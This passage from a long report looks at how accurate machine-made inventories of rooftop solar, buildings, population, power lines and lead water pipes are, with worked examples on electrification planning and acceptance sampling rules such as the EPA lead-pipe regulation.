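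Grid operators pay some power stations to stand by as reserve in case forecasts are wrong. The 2024 French paper lists higher reserve requirements among the effects of poor rooftop solar data, along with supply imbalances and overloaded lines. Reserve is meant for errors that vary in direction, like those in weather forecasts, but an error in recorded solar capacity skews forecasts in the same direction every sunny day. Correcting the register once is cheaper than paying for extra reserve every summer.

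The French findings matter most for the capacity of local lines. Suppose a transformer can carry 500 kilowatts and the register shows 300 kilowatts of panels beyond it. On a bright day, with the panels at 80% of their rating and local consumption at 50 kilowatts, the transformer sends 190 kilowatts back up the line, well within its limit. If the register lists only 39% of the true capacity, as in Corse-du-Sud, there are 769 kilowatts of panels and the return flow is 565 kilowatts. An engineer relying on the register would approve more panels on a line whose transformer is already overloaded. The 39% is an average for a whole département, so the register will miss more on some lines there and little or nothing on others.

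Neither an accurate national total nor a formula for dividing it among regions helps this engineer. *Modelling Regional Solar Photovoltaic Capacity in Great Britain* (2025) uses such a formula, based on land cover, mainly built-up and farmed areas, to help operators see where capacity is likely to concentrate. That is reasonable for regional planning, but a formula of this kind gives similar places similar amounts of solar and can't show that one distributor's records are missing. Britain's official local figures are still new. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero announced the first regional breakdown in its August 2026 press release, *First regional solar breakdown as installations hit record highs*.

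When a fault disturbs the grid's voltage, many small inverters may disconnect at once, and planners need to simulate this beforehand. In October 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 901, which directs NERC, the body responsible for North America's grid reliability, to write standards for solar, wind and battery systems that use inverters. This includes small systems on local lines if together they materially affect the main grid. If nobody can collect accurate data on these small systems, the order calls for estimates.

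A count of panels from aerial photographs could supply one part of such an estimate, the capacity on each part of the network. It would not show how the inverters behave, which depends on their settings and therefore on the rules in force when the owner bought them. Photographs from several years can help narrow down that date, and OpenPVMapper records when each system first and last appeared. Such counts are probably needed more in the United States than in France. Kasmi and colleagues note that the main American dataset on small solar systems is a voluntary compilation from 72 organisations in 31 states. If records get lost when they pass from one organisation to another, as the French results suggest, the American gaps should be larger. The team offers this as a prediction that others can test with the same method.

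### Pakistan

Pakistan's electricity regulator lists about 5 to 6 gigawatts of solar capacity among customers with net metering, which credits them for the power they send to the grid. Kasmi and colleagues cite an independent estimate of 27.5 to 33.5 gigawatts, based on satellite mapping and a household survey, and say the gap opened within roughly two years. Many of the missing systems may be legal, since a household that uses all its own solar power has no reason to apply for net metering.

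With a gap of that size, the operator can't estimate solar output by multiplying yield by registered capacity. At a yield of 0.6, the register implies about 3 gigawatts of output and the independent estimate implies 16 to 20. The independent estimate has a margin of ±18.2%, or more than five gigawatts of capacity either way. That is poor by French standards, but the estimate is still a far better basis for planning than the register. Capture–recapture offers little help here because a list of net-metering customers leaves out a whole class of users by design, so its overlap with a satellite map is very weak evidence of how many of those users the map has missed.

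## Planning electricity supply where no building register exists

In Pakistan, planners could at least compare the satellite estimate with an incomplete register. Planners working in Africa usually have less information about buildings. *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* (Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues, 2024) reports that no African country had an openly available national building dataset from an official source. In Africa and much of South Asia, machine-drawn footprints are the main evidence of where people live.

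Planners use machine-made building inventories to decide how to supply people who have no electricity. *How High-Resolution Geospatial Data Unlocks Smarter Capital Deployment for Energy Access* (Ronoh, 2026) puts their number at about 655 million, nearly 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Funders committed less than $2.5 billion to new connections there in 2023, but reaching everyone by 2035 would cost $15 billion a year. So planners look for the cheapest way to serve each settlement. They can extend the national grid, build a mini-grid (a small local network with its own generator), or give each house a stand-alone solar system.

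### From roofs to a least-cost plan

DRE Atlas, an online planning platform for 58 countries, covers most of the steps from images to plan. The World Bank, its energy programme ESMAP and the International Finance Corporation commissioned it, and its documentation gives the settings used at each step.

1. The developers merged Google's and Microsoft's footprints and set aside structures under 15 square metres, which are mostly sheds, outdoor kitchens and animal shelters. In seven countries with poor coverage they added OpenStreetMap buildings or building counts from WorldPop, a population-mapping group at the University of Southampton.
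2. A clustering algorithm grouped the buildings into settlements. It looks for buildings with at least 20 neighbours within 150 metres and joins them up. In some sparsely populated countries, three neighbours are enough. This produced more than 1.8 million settlements.
3. Each building of 15 square metres or more counts as one future connection. To estimate population, the developers divided each country's urban and rural populations by its urban and rural building counts, then multiplied the resulting people per building by the number of buildings in each settlement.
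4. Roof size determines demand. A building over 200 square metres gets 1.1 kilowatt-hours a day and one of 120 to 200 gets 0.65. Among smaller buildings, 10% get 0.65 and 90% get 0.3, an average of 0.335.
5. Software measured the straight-line distance from each settlement to the nearest known power line and recorded whether satellites detect light there at night.

The atlas doesn't choose among the options, so planners use a tool such as OnSSET, an open-source program that calculates the cost of each option for every settlement and picks the cheapest. Kenya's Energy Act of 2019 requires County Energy Plans, and WRI Africa reports that another mapping tool, the World Resources Institute's Energy Access Explorer, already informs their design. Kenya has no detailed record of where its small solar systems are, so planners can't easily tell which homes already have some power.

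An error early in the chain can grow or shrink in later steps. Suppose a hamlet has 24 buildings, all within 150 metres of one another. If the models detect 80% of them, the 19 found are too few for the standard clustering rule, and the atlas omits the whole hamlet. Merged outlines affect the demand estimate less. If a model draws two 70-square-metre houses as one 140-square-metre building, estimated demand drops only from 0.67 to 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day, but the number of connections to pay for falls from two to one.

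The population step hides errors that are the same everywhere. If the models miss a fifth of a country's buildings, the estimated number of people per building is a quarter too high, but the national total is still right. Systematic errors that differ between places shift the estimated population from districts where the models miss many buildings to districts where they miss few. The connection counts are not adjusted to match a national total, so they are too low wherever the models miss buildings.

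### When an undercount changes the choice

In an invented example, extending the grid to a settlement costs $200,000 plus $150 per household, and stand-alone systems cost $900 per household. The grid is cheaper above

break-even size = fixed cost ÷ (stand-alone cost per household − grid cost per household) = 200,000 ÷ (900 − 150) ≈ 267 households

A settlement of 300 households should therefore be connected to the grid, at $245,000, instead of getting solar systems at $270,000. If the inventory's recall is 80% and it has no false entries, the settlement appears to have 240 households. The grid then seems to cost $236,000 and solar $216,000, so the planner chooses solar and spends $25,000 more than necessary.

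Here are five such settlements, all at the same distance from the grid and all counted at 80% recall:

| True households | Counted | Cheapest option | Option chosen | Planned cost | Actual cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | Solar | Solar | $108,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| 280 | 224 | Grid | Solar | $201,600 | $252,000 | $242,000 |
| 300 | 240 | Grid | Solar | $216,000 | $270,000 | $245,000 |
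| 320 | 256 | Grid | Solar | $230,400 | $288,000 | $248,000 |
| 600 | 480 | Grid | Grid | $272,000 | $290,000 | $290,000 |
| 1,650 | 1,320 | | | $1,028,000 | $1,235,000 | $1,160,000 |

Three of the five get the wrong option. As with the flood rankings, the mistakes are near the cut-off, but the closest ones add little cost because the two options cost nearly the same there. The bigger problem is that the bill is $207,000, or 20%, above the plan. Only $75,000 of that comes from wrong choices. The other $132,000 is for serving households the planner didn't know about, and if nobody finds that money, 330 households stay without power.

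Including a mini-grid among the options creates a second cut-off. If a mini-grid costs $60,000 plus $550 per household, it is the cheapest option between about 171 and 350 households. The settlement of 300 then gets the right option with either count. But a settlement of 400, counted as 320, gets a mini-grid when it should get a grid connection, and the builder sizes the generator for 320 households.

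### How far the footprint lists disagree

An error of 20% is small compared with the differences Chamberlain and colleagues found between building lists for Africa. They compared four products as of January 2023: Google's, Microsoft's, one from the mapping company Ecopia, and OpenStreetMap, which volunteers had mostly drawn by hand. For Oromia, a large region of Ethiopia, Google listed 14.8 million buildings, Ecopia 13.2 million and Microsoft 2.2 million. Even the 12% gap between Google and Ecopia could matter. If it held in every settlement, one with 250 households on Ecopia's list would have about 280 on Google's, and the cheaper option would change from solar to the grid.

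The team also divided the continent into cells about 100 metres wide. For each pair of products, it took the cells where at least one had a building and calculated the share where both did. In the median country this overlap was 60% for Google and Ecopia, 33% for comparisons involving Microsoft and 21% for those involving OpenStreetMap. Agreement was much higher in towns. Between the three machine-made lists in southern Africa, the median overlap was 94% in urban centres and 65% in the countryside, where most of the people without electricity live.

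Microsoft left out of its dataset areas where its images dated from before 2014, and areas where it thought it was unlikely to detect buildings, based broadly on distance from roads and population centres. Electrification planners are most interested in those remote areas. Some big cities were missing too, including Kinshasa.

These figures are out of date, since Google and Microsoft have both released more data. A merged list like the one behind the DRE Atlas fills many of the gaps, but it also includes the false entries from both lists. Chamberlain and colleagues had no reference data, so they could show that the products differ but not which was right. Google's counts may be higher partly because of how its model draws buildings, as its average footprint was consistently the smallest of the four. In the World Bank benchmark, which did have reference data, scattered farmsteads were among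 the hardest places to map.

### Missing people or misplaced people

Many planners start from a gridded population map, which shows the estimated number of people in each small square of land. Its makers usually divide each district's census total among the squares, using satellite maps of buildings, night lights and roads.

*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tested five such maps against counts of people displaced by dams. Dam builders have to compensate the people they move, so they usually count them carefully. The paper compared those counts with the number of people each map placed inside the later reservoir, for 307 areas in 35 countries and map years from 1975 to 2010. Every map was too low, by 53% for WorldPop, the most accurate, and by 84% for GHS-POP, the European Commission's map. The paper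 concluded that even the most accurate dataset underestimates the rural population by half, though WorldPop's error shrank from about −80% in its 2000 map to −32% in its 2010 map.

Two groups rejected that conclusion. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, calculated that it would mean one to 2.6 billion uncounted people. They raised several objections:

- Families sometimes leave long before a dam opens. At Brombachsee in Germany, the authorities bought up the settlements soon after the project began, almost 30 years before it was complete. A map for a date ten years before completion would correctly show few people there, but the test would count this as an error.
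- Percentages exaggerate errors in tiny places. Only about 13 people lived at another German site, so a map showing seven or eight would be around 40% too low.
- China supplied 203 of the 307 areas. Without them, the error of one map, GRUMP, shrank from −66.9% to −12.2%, while WorldPop's grew from −53.4% to −71.2%.

The last point makes it hard to say which map a planner should prefer. It doesn't make the maps any better overall, because the average result across all five stayed about the same.

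Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include makers of several of the tested maps, argue in their 2025 paper *Reply to* that the test singles out a known weakness. The models treat today's reservoirs as if they had always existed, and they miss houses that have since been demolished or flooded. A map of the year 2000 made this way shows nobody in a valley that flooded in 2008 and places its residents in nearby grid squares. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the differences largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. Uhl and colleagues estimate that displacement by reservoirs affects less than 2% of the world's rural population.

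The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a note later added to Aalto University's article about the study, *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, the researchers say that people the maps put in the wrong place may still have been counted. The replies to the study are convincing on the global total, and a sample of valleys that later flooded is a poor guide to villages that were not flooded.

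For electrification, though, misplacing people on the map is not much better than missing them. A health ministry ordering vaccines for a district can ignore a shift of five kilometres, but moving 60 of the hypothetical settlement's 300 households that far leaves it with 240 and changes how it would be supplied. The direction of the shift also matters. Koebe and colleagues note that the maps typically assign people in small rural settlements to the nearest larger one, which would make the larger settlement look like a better candidate for the grid and the smaller one a worse candidate.

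### Predicting where the power lines run

The cost of a grid extension depends mostly on its length, so planners also need to know where the lines are. Utilities often have no digital map of their smaller lines or don't publish one. The DRE Atlas found no grid data for six of its 58 countries and warns that the public data for the rest can be incomplete and out of date.

Software can fill the gap by predicting where lines run. It picks out places lit at night, treats each as having a line, and connects them by the cheapest routes, which usually follow roads. An open map of the world's medium-voltage lines made this way was right about whether a line was present in 75% of 15-kilometre squares across 14 countries. Much of that accuracy came from squares without lines. The map showed a line in 60% of the squares that had one, partly because many connected villages are too dim to stand out from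 the background.

At that resolution, the distance to the nearest line can easily be wrong by five kilometres. If the invented $200,000 extension costs $20,000 per kilometre, it is ten kilometres long. If the line is really five kilometres away, the break-even size falls from 267 households to 133, and if it is fifteen kilometres away, the break-even size rises to 400. For a settlement of 300 households, this error matters more than missing a fifth of the houses.

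Aerial photographs show much more detail. *PGRID* (2024) describes a method for tracing the layout of local networks in images of a refugee settlement in Turkana, Kenya, with precision between 0.75 and 0.83 and recall of 0.81 to 0.82. That is accurate enough to show which streets have lines, but planners need drone or similar images of every place they want to map.

Living near a line also doesn't guarantee having electricity. Afrobarometer's *Persistent Access and Connectivity Gaps Leave Majority of Africans Without Reliable Power* (2026) reports that 72% of Africans live in areas with a grid, but only 60% of households are connected to one, and 43% of people have a supply that works most or all of the time. For an unconnected house beside a working line, the fixed cost of extension is close to zero, so the grid is the cheapest option at any settlement size. The family probably lacks power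 because of the connection fee or the bill. A plan based only on distance would either count that house as served or, if the map lacked the line, give it a solar system it may not need.

### Estimating access and use for each building

Neither footprints nor line maps show who has power, so researchers have tried to detect it directly. HREA, a University of Michigan project, estimates access settlement by settlement from night-time satellite images. Sun-Connect's *Lost in the dark* summarises a 2024 study by Brian Min and colleagues that used images from nearly 3,000 nights and checked its classifications against ground surveys. The study found at least 1.18 billion people with no sign of electricity use visible from space, 60% more than the official figure of 733 million without access. The two figures measure different things, since a family with one indoor bulb and an unreliable connection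 officially has access but produces almost no light visible from space.

*Africa's electricity access planners turn to geospatial mapping* (International Energy Agency, 2024) describes a model that the agency built with MIT and other partners to estimate electricity access and demand for individual buildings in Ghana, Senegal and Uganda. The team matched utility meter readings to customers' locations, then trained the model to predict consumption from satellite images, building footprints and other data such as internet speeds. The model was over 80% accurate in identifying which buildings have electricity, and its error in estimating demand was 40% lower than that of commonly used tools.

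Overall accuracy can hide serious errors here too. In a hypothetical town, 750 of 1,000 buildings are connected to the grid. A model that classifies 88% of the connected buildings and 60% of the unconnected ones correctly is 81% accurate overall. It lists 240 buildings as unserved, but 90 of them already have power. It also misses 100 of the 250 buildings without power. A solar company working from this list would waste more than a third of its visits. Planners should ask for separate accuracy rates for connected and unconnected buildings in each type of area.

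In *Predicting Levels of Household Electricity Consumption in Low Access Settings*, Fobi (2022) predicted consumption for 5.3 million residential buildings in Kenya and compared the results with a World Bank household survey. The correlation was 0.82 without Nairobi, which the survey had over-sampled, and 0.64 with it. Comparing predictions with an outside survey is a stronger test than checking them against more meter readings from the same utility. But, as with the solar panels, a strong correlation does not show that the predicted amounts are right. According to Columbia University, electrification planners have adopted the estimates to design supply for communities without power.

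All models that learn from meters have no meter data for unconnected homes, so they have to assume that a family without power would use as much as a connected family in a similar house. Families who could afford to connect early are probably richer than their neighbours, so the estimates are likely to be too high. Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that works with the IEA on the model, describes the available meter data as sparse.

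Overestimating demand makes plans favour the grid. In the invented example, suppose a solar system costs $900 for a household that uses little electricity and $1,500 for one that uses more. Assuming the higher use lowers the break-even size from 267 households to 148. The IEA found that many connected buildings in the three countries it studied use much less electricity than planners' common benchmarks, so a plan based on those benchmarks may extend lines to villages that would have been cheaper to serve with solar. Variation in demand among customers matters as well as the average. Modelling several types of customer instead of one has produced least-cost plans that were 9% cheaper and cut the grid's share of supply from 89% to 77%.

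### An imperfect map or an old census

Despite these errors, a planner is often better off with the map than with a census that may be ten or fifteen years old. Suppose a village has grown by 3% a year since a census 15 years ago and now has 300 households. The census figure of 193 is 36% too low, while the inventory's is 20% too low. Census results also usually give totals for a district, not the position of each hamlet, and they can miss people. Koebe and colleagues mention that Paraguay's census may have missed a quarter of the population.

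The census and the building footprints work better together. The census, adjusted for growth, gives the district's total, and the footprints show how to divide it. This corrects any footprint error that is uniform within the district, but a thatched village will still get too small a share if the model misses its houses more often than those of the market town.

Visiting every village to collect better data before planning would be slow and expensive, and undocumented villages would probably wait longest. Ronoh points out that checking a project costs an investor about the same whether it is large or small, so investors prefer large deals in well-documented places.

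A planner can keep the visits to a minimum by sending surveyors only where the answer could change the plan. If tests on the ground show that the inventory's counts in a region run from 20% too low to 10% too high, then in the invented example the choice between grid and solar is in doubt only for settlements with a count between

267 × 0.8 ≈ 213 and 267 × 1.1 ≈ 293

Solar is cheaper for settlements with fewer than 213 homes in the inventory, even if it has missed a fifth of the homes there. Above 293, the grid is cheaper even if false entries have inflated the count by a tenth. Settlements in between need a household count on the ground and a check of where the nearest power line actually is. Hamlets dropped in the clustering step are missing from all three groups, so surveyors also need to visit some places where the map shows no settlement.

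## Setting an acceptance rule

In the electrification example, surveyors had to visit only the settlements where the inventory's errors could change the plan. An acceptance rule applies the same reasoning before an agency adopts an inventory. The agency writes down which decision the inventory will serve, how large an error would change that decision, how many entries to check and how to pick them, who checks them, and what happens if the inventory fails. It should do this before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people may be tempted to accept whatever figure came out. The review of USA Structures found a precision of 99.43%, but an agency can't judge whether that is good enough unless it has decided what precision it needs.

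### From a decision to a pass mark

In an invented example, a county sizes its flood shelters from a building inventory and builds 12% more places than the listed homes need. If the inventory lists 90% of the homes, the shelters have enough places for everyone (0.90 × 1.12 ≈ 1.01), so the county needs a recall of at least 90%.

The formula that earlier gave 246 buildings for a recall of about 80% also gives the number of real homes to check here. Testers with no idea what recall to expect put in 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, that is

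1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

If recall is near 90%, the same 384 homes give a margin of about three points.

Besides the margin, the county needs a rule for which results pass. A measured recall of 91% could easily come from an inventory whose true recall is 89%. The county could accept any result of 90% or more, which means at least 346 of the 384 homes, or require the whole 95% interval to lie above 90%, which means at least 356. The table shows how often each rule would accept inventories of different quality.

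| True recall | Accepted if 346 or more are found | Accepted if 356 or more are found |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| 90% | 52% | 4% |
| 92% | 92% | 35% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 98% |

The lenient rule accepts an inventory that is too poor for planning the shelters about one time in eight. The strict rule almost never does, but it rejects an adequate inventory with 92% recall two times in three. Factories face the same choice when they inspect deliveries. Their method, called acceptance sampling, sets a sample size and the greatest number of faults allowed, which are 384 and 28 under the strict rule here. The strict rule makes sense if overcrowded shelters would be dangerous and the county has another way to count homes. A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake.

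The rule should also limit retesting. If the maker of the 88% inventory may retest with a fresh sample each time, it has nearly an even chance of passing the lenient rule at least once in five attempts without improving the inventory.

Some decisions tolerate hardly any errors, and a sample may then contain none. That does not prove there are none. If a share p of entries is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

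highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no errors in 300 checks, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 500 wrong entries in a list of 50,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

### The American rule on lead pipes

The most complete public example of such a rule concerns water pipes. A service line is the pipe that connects a building to the water main, and in older American towns it may be made of lead. The lines are underground and the records are often poor, so many utilities have to infer the material. Some use a model trained on the age and location of buildings and on lines that crews have already dug up. The result is a machine-made inventory, although it doesn't come from aerial images.

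*National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper*, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in October 2024, requires utilities to replace lead lines and some galvanized steel ones. Most utilities must finish by the end of 2037. They filed a first inventory in October 2024 and owe an improved one by 1 November 2027. EPA began using the inventories to allot federal replacement funds starting with fiscal year 2025 (EPA, 2025).

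EPA's national estimate fell from 9 million lead lines to 4 million when the agency replaced a survey of utilities with the utilities' own preliminary inventories. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, is sceptical because both estimates depend on what utilities report and on assumptions about lines of unknown material.

EPA's final guidance, *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (August 2026), encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, and encourages state regulators to allow them. (LCRI stands for Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, the usual name of the 2024 rule.) In the simplest model, a utility inspects a random sample of its lines of unknown material. If none is lead, it may list the rest as non-lead with state approval. The state sets the confidence level and margin of error. If the sample contains any lead, the utility may have to treat parts of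 its network separately or use another method.

This acceptance plan allows zero faults in the sample, but it is less strict than it sounds. A district with 10,000 unknown lines, 50 of them lead, would pass a check of 300 lines about 22% of the time, and the inventory would then list all 50 lead lines as safe.

The guidance is not binding. Environmental groups objected that it gives utilities ways to put off replacing pipes (Willson, 2026, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*).

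### A required sample with no failure limit

The 2024 rule itself adds a check that utilities can't skip without a waiver. EPA (2024) describes the steps in a fact sheet:

1. The utility takes all the lines it lists as non-lead and sets aside those it has the best evidence for: lines installed after a lead ban, lines that someone has inspected at two or more points, and former lead lines that it has replaced. The rest are the validation pool, which includes lines that a model classified.
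2. It works out the number of checks from the size of the pool. A pool of fewer than 1,500 lines needs 20% of them checked. Larger pools need between 322 and 384.
3. It draws that number of lines at random.
4. It looks at the outside of each pipe at two points. If the utility and the customer each own part of the line, it checks both parts.
5. It reports any lead it finds to the state, with the method that had wrongly classified the line.

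EPA (2024) explains in its technical support document that it chose the sample sizes for 95% confidence and adapted the method from Michigan's environment department. The largest figure is the 384 calculated above. For smaller pools the number falls, because each check covers a larger part of the pool:

n = 384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ N)

If N is the top of each size band, this gives EPA's figures to within about one line.

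The 20% rule gives much weaker assurance to the smallest towns. When the checked fifth of a pool contains no lead, as many as 12 or 13 lead lines could plausibly remain in the rest, almost regardless of the pool's size. That is about 1% of a pool of 1,000 and 12% of a pool of 100.

EPA is precise about how to sample but much less precise about what counts as failure. A utility that finds lead must correct the inventory and do whatever the state requires. EPA advises it to work out whether the mistake was isolated or the identification method is at fault. If the method is at fault, the utility may have to move some lines back to "unknown". The fact sheet gives no error count or rate for telling the two cases apart. Suppose a utility checks 384 lines from a pool of 60,000 and finds four made of lead. The pool could then plausibly contain between about 170 and about 1,600 lead lines. One state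 could treat the four as isolated errors while another rejects the method.

A single sample for the whole pool can also miss a fault in one method. In an invented city, a model cleared 43,000 of the 400,000 lines in the pool, and 3% of those it cleared are lead. Only about 41 of the 384 checks would fall on model-cleared lines, and there is a 29% chance that none of the 41 would find lead. If the city drew 384 lines from the model's group alone, it would almost certainly find some. A state that approves a model could ask for this separate sample.

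Most utilities have until the end of 2034 to finish the check, so a lead line that a model has wrongly cleared could go undetected for years. A utility that found the error at the deadline would have only three more years to find and replace similar lines. Utilities can get a waiver if they completed an equally strict check before November 2027, and EPA suggests that inspections done to test a model can count as that check. This saves a lot of digging, and it is sound if the utility chose the lines at random and kept them out of the model's training data.

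In late 2026 the rule was in force but being challenged in court. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, argues, among other things, that having access to the private part of a line does not give a utility control over it. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 30 September, with environmental and community groups on EPA's side (NRDC, *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule*, 2026). Kutzing and McProud, two consultants to utilities, expect a ruling around spring 2027 and report in *Challenges to the LCRI* that the judges did not seem fully persuaded by either side. If the court decides that EPA can't regulate the private part, the two-point inspection may have to change too.

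### What New York's utilities filed

New York State publishes the method behind each entry in its lead-pipe inventory, so outsiders can compare lines that a model classified with lines that crews inspected. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) makes this comparison for the 153 localities with at least 100 model-classified addresses. In each of 75 localities, every model-classified address had the same recorded material. These localities accounted for 125,990 addresses, or 57% of the total.

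A uniform result can be correct, since a town built after the lead ban should have no lead. Sohail therefore looked at what each locality's own crews had found. In 68 of the 75, the crews had found essentially no lead or had checked too few lines to tell. In the other seven, physical checks contradicted the model's uniform result, though in one, Troy, chance could explain the mismatch. East Rochester used a model to classify 472 addresses, all as non-lead, but its crews had dug up 557 other lines and found lead in 9.7% of them.

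New York City, whose five boroughs are among the seven, used a model to list 43,215 addresses as non-lead. These buildings are newer than average, which explains part of the difference. But 7,782 of the addresses are in buildings from before 1940, and crews who checked lines to such buildings in the city found lead in 12.9%. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 7,782 would have lead lines. Sohail's age-adjusted estimates for all 43,215 addresses range from about 1,150 to 1,450 with lead lines.

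Those estimates assume that, in buildings of the same age, the lines crews checked resemble the lines the model cleared. The city may have sent crews to the doubtful addresses and used the model only for the obvious ones, in which case the true number would be lower. Sohail accepts that the published file doesn't show whether this happened and makes no claim about the model's accuracy.

Sohail also calculates, from zero lead entries among the 43,215, that the rate is below 0.0085% with 95% confidence. That bound describes how often the city *recorded* lead for this group. It is not evidence about the pipes, because the rule of three can bound the rate of lead pipes only if the pipes themselves were checked.

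New York's health department had asked for most of what an acceptance rule needs. According to Sohail, its guidance warns that a model's output "typically needs physical verification," asks utilities for a random verification plan and the model's confidence interval, and lets the state change the required number of checks as results come in. But 23 of the 153 localities had physically checked no lines, and the number of model-classified addresses in the state changed by only 63 over fourteen months. A regulator could at least question every utility whose model gives the same answer for every address, which takes one search of the file.

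### Flint with and without the model

Flint, Michigan, used a model to decide where to dig for lead pipes first, which requires much less accuracy than deciding where never to dig. In April 2014 the city changed its water source without treating the water properly, and its corroding pipes released lead. Officials didn't know which homes had lead lines. They found over 100,000 index cards and a set of marked-up maps, but of the 1,489 lines that were listed in these records as copper and later checked, a quarter were not copper throughout.

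In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) trained a model on property data, these records, water tests and the lines crews had dug up. Its accuracy was 91.6% on 1,606 homes held back from training. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but its other results, including a 97% success rate at finding hazardous lines, make sense only if the two figures are swapped. If so, the model missed 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones.

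How many hazardous lines would end up on a "safe" list depends on how common they are:

| In 1,000 homes | Hazardous lines | Listed as safe | Of these, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with many lead lines | 770 | 191 | 23 (12%) |
| Area with few | 100 | 660 | 3 (0.5%) |

The first row uses the share of hazardous lines in the paper's cost example. A model with these error rates is excellent for choosing where to dig in both areas, but it would be unacceptable for telling a family in the first area that its pipe is safe.

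In 2018 the city brought in a new engineering firm, which did not use the model. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* (2019) gives the counts, taken from *The Atlantic*:

| | Homes checked | Homes with pipes to replace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018 to mid-December, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |

Eric Schwartz, one of the modellers, put the earlier share higher, at 80 to 82 of every 100 homes the city visited to replace a line (Michigan Public, *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, 2019).

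Abandoning the model doesn't explain all of the drop. Lead gets harder to find as crews remove it, and Abernethy and colleagues say that politics and logistics often decided which homes got new pipes in the early period. The results by voting precinct are better evidence. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the firm's digging in 2018 with the model's predictions. In the five precincts where the firm dug most, crews opened 1,565 lines and found lead in about 130, while the model had predicted about 300. In the five precincts that the model ranked highest, the firm dug only 74 lines all year, and nearly all had lead. The model's ranking was right, although it overstated how much lead there was in the low-risk areas. The team was judging its own model, but it used excavation results that the city had to make public.

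The modellers also calculated the cost. Flint paid contractors $5,000 to replace a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace, so with a hit rate of r,

cost per replaced line = 5,000 + (1 ÷ r − 1) × 3,000

At 70% this is about $6,300, and at 15% it is $22,000.

In a February 2019 legal settlement, the city agreed to resume using the model. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city had to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model rated most likely to have hazardous lines. The hit rate returned nearly to its earlier level that year.

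Mayor Karen Weaver still wanted crews to check every line in the city. Residents had seen neighbours get new pipes while theirs stayed in the ground. Crews had also exposed only short sections of some pipes and wrongly recorded the whole line as copper. EPA later demanded two inspection points, which guards against that mistake. Schwartz supported checking every line and argued for using the model to set the order.

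Crews inspected the last line in the summer of 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports about 31,930 excavated addresses, with 11,600 lead lines replaced, another 1,380 cut and capped, and 18,950 copper lines. Hazardous lines were found at about 41% of addresses. In late 2016 the modellers had estimated that the city needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements. Empty homes that crews never dug may account for some of the difference, since about a third of Flint's homes were vacant. The early digs were also a poor basis for a citywide total because they were concentrated in three neighbourhoods, and 165 of the first 171 found lead. Abernethy and colleagues recognised this and began choosing some inspections at random.

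### What other regimes demand

Most frameworks for official data tell an agency what to measure and leave the pass mark to the agency.

ISO 19157, the international standard on geographic data quality, names the main elements: completeness, logical consistency, positional accuracy, the correctness of classes and attributes, and temporal quality. Completeness covers both missing and surplus entries, so it corresponds to recall and precision. The standard sets no minimum level for any element. An agency writes its own levels into a product specification, and they bind a supplier only if a contract or law refers to them. ISO 19157 is therefore a good checklist, but an inventory that complies with it may still have a documented error of 40%.

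The UN Economic Commission for Europe's quality framework for statistical algorithms covers accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. It is voluntary and sets no numerical limits. Its main use is to make a national statistical office compare a model with the method it would replace. A model with 85% accuracy might then be acceptable if the human coders it would replace agree with each other only 80% of the time.

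EU law requires national statistical authorities to follow the European Statistics Code of Practice, whose standards include measuring and documenting errors. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics also has a statutory basis, and a regulator can withdraw a statistic's accredited status. Neither code sets a limit on acceptable error. Both cover only statistics, so a flood agency's building list or a grid operator's solar map may fall outside them, even if it influences more spending than many published statistics do.

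The EU's farm payment system comes closest to having a full acceptance rule. Member states must run an area monitoring system that uses satellite images to check whether farmers are meeting the conditions for subsidies. Under the 2021 regulation on managing the payments, each country assesses the quality of this system every year, using a method set by the EU, and reports the result to the European Commission by 15 February. A country that finds deficiencies must fix them, and if it doesn't, the Commission can demand an action plan. The regulation contains no error limit and leaves such details to the EU's method. But because the assessment is repeated every year, a model that gets worse with new crops or new satellites should not go unnoticed for long.

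Swiss land-use statistics apply an acceptance rule to each entry instead of the whole inventory. The Federal Statistical Office classifies about 4.1 million points, one for every hectare of the country, and interpreters used to do this by eye from aerial photographs. The office has developed a deep-learning model to classify the points where the model's confidence is high enough, and interpreters classify the rest.

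Such a cut-off controls quality only if the model makes few errors when its confidence is high. In a hypothetical example, the model classifies 600,000 points on its own and gets 2% wrong, leaving 12,000 errors that no interpreter will see. The office can detect such errors by also sending interpreters a random sample of the confident points, without showing them the model's answer. Even if interpreters find no errors in 300 of these points, up to 6,000 of the 600,000 could still be wrong. The sample needs extra points where land use has changed, because a model that wrongly reports "no change" on 1% of points could miss most of the change in a region where little land changes.

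| Regime | Numerical limits | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US lead-pipe rule | Sample size, but no failure limit | Yes, for water utilities |
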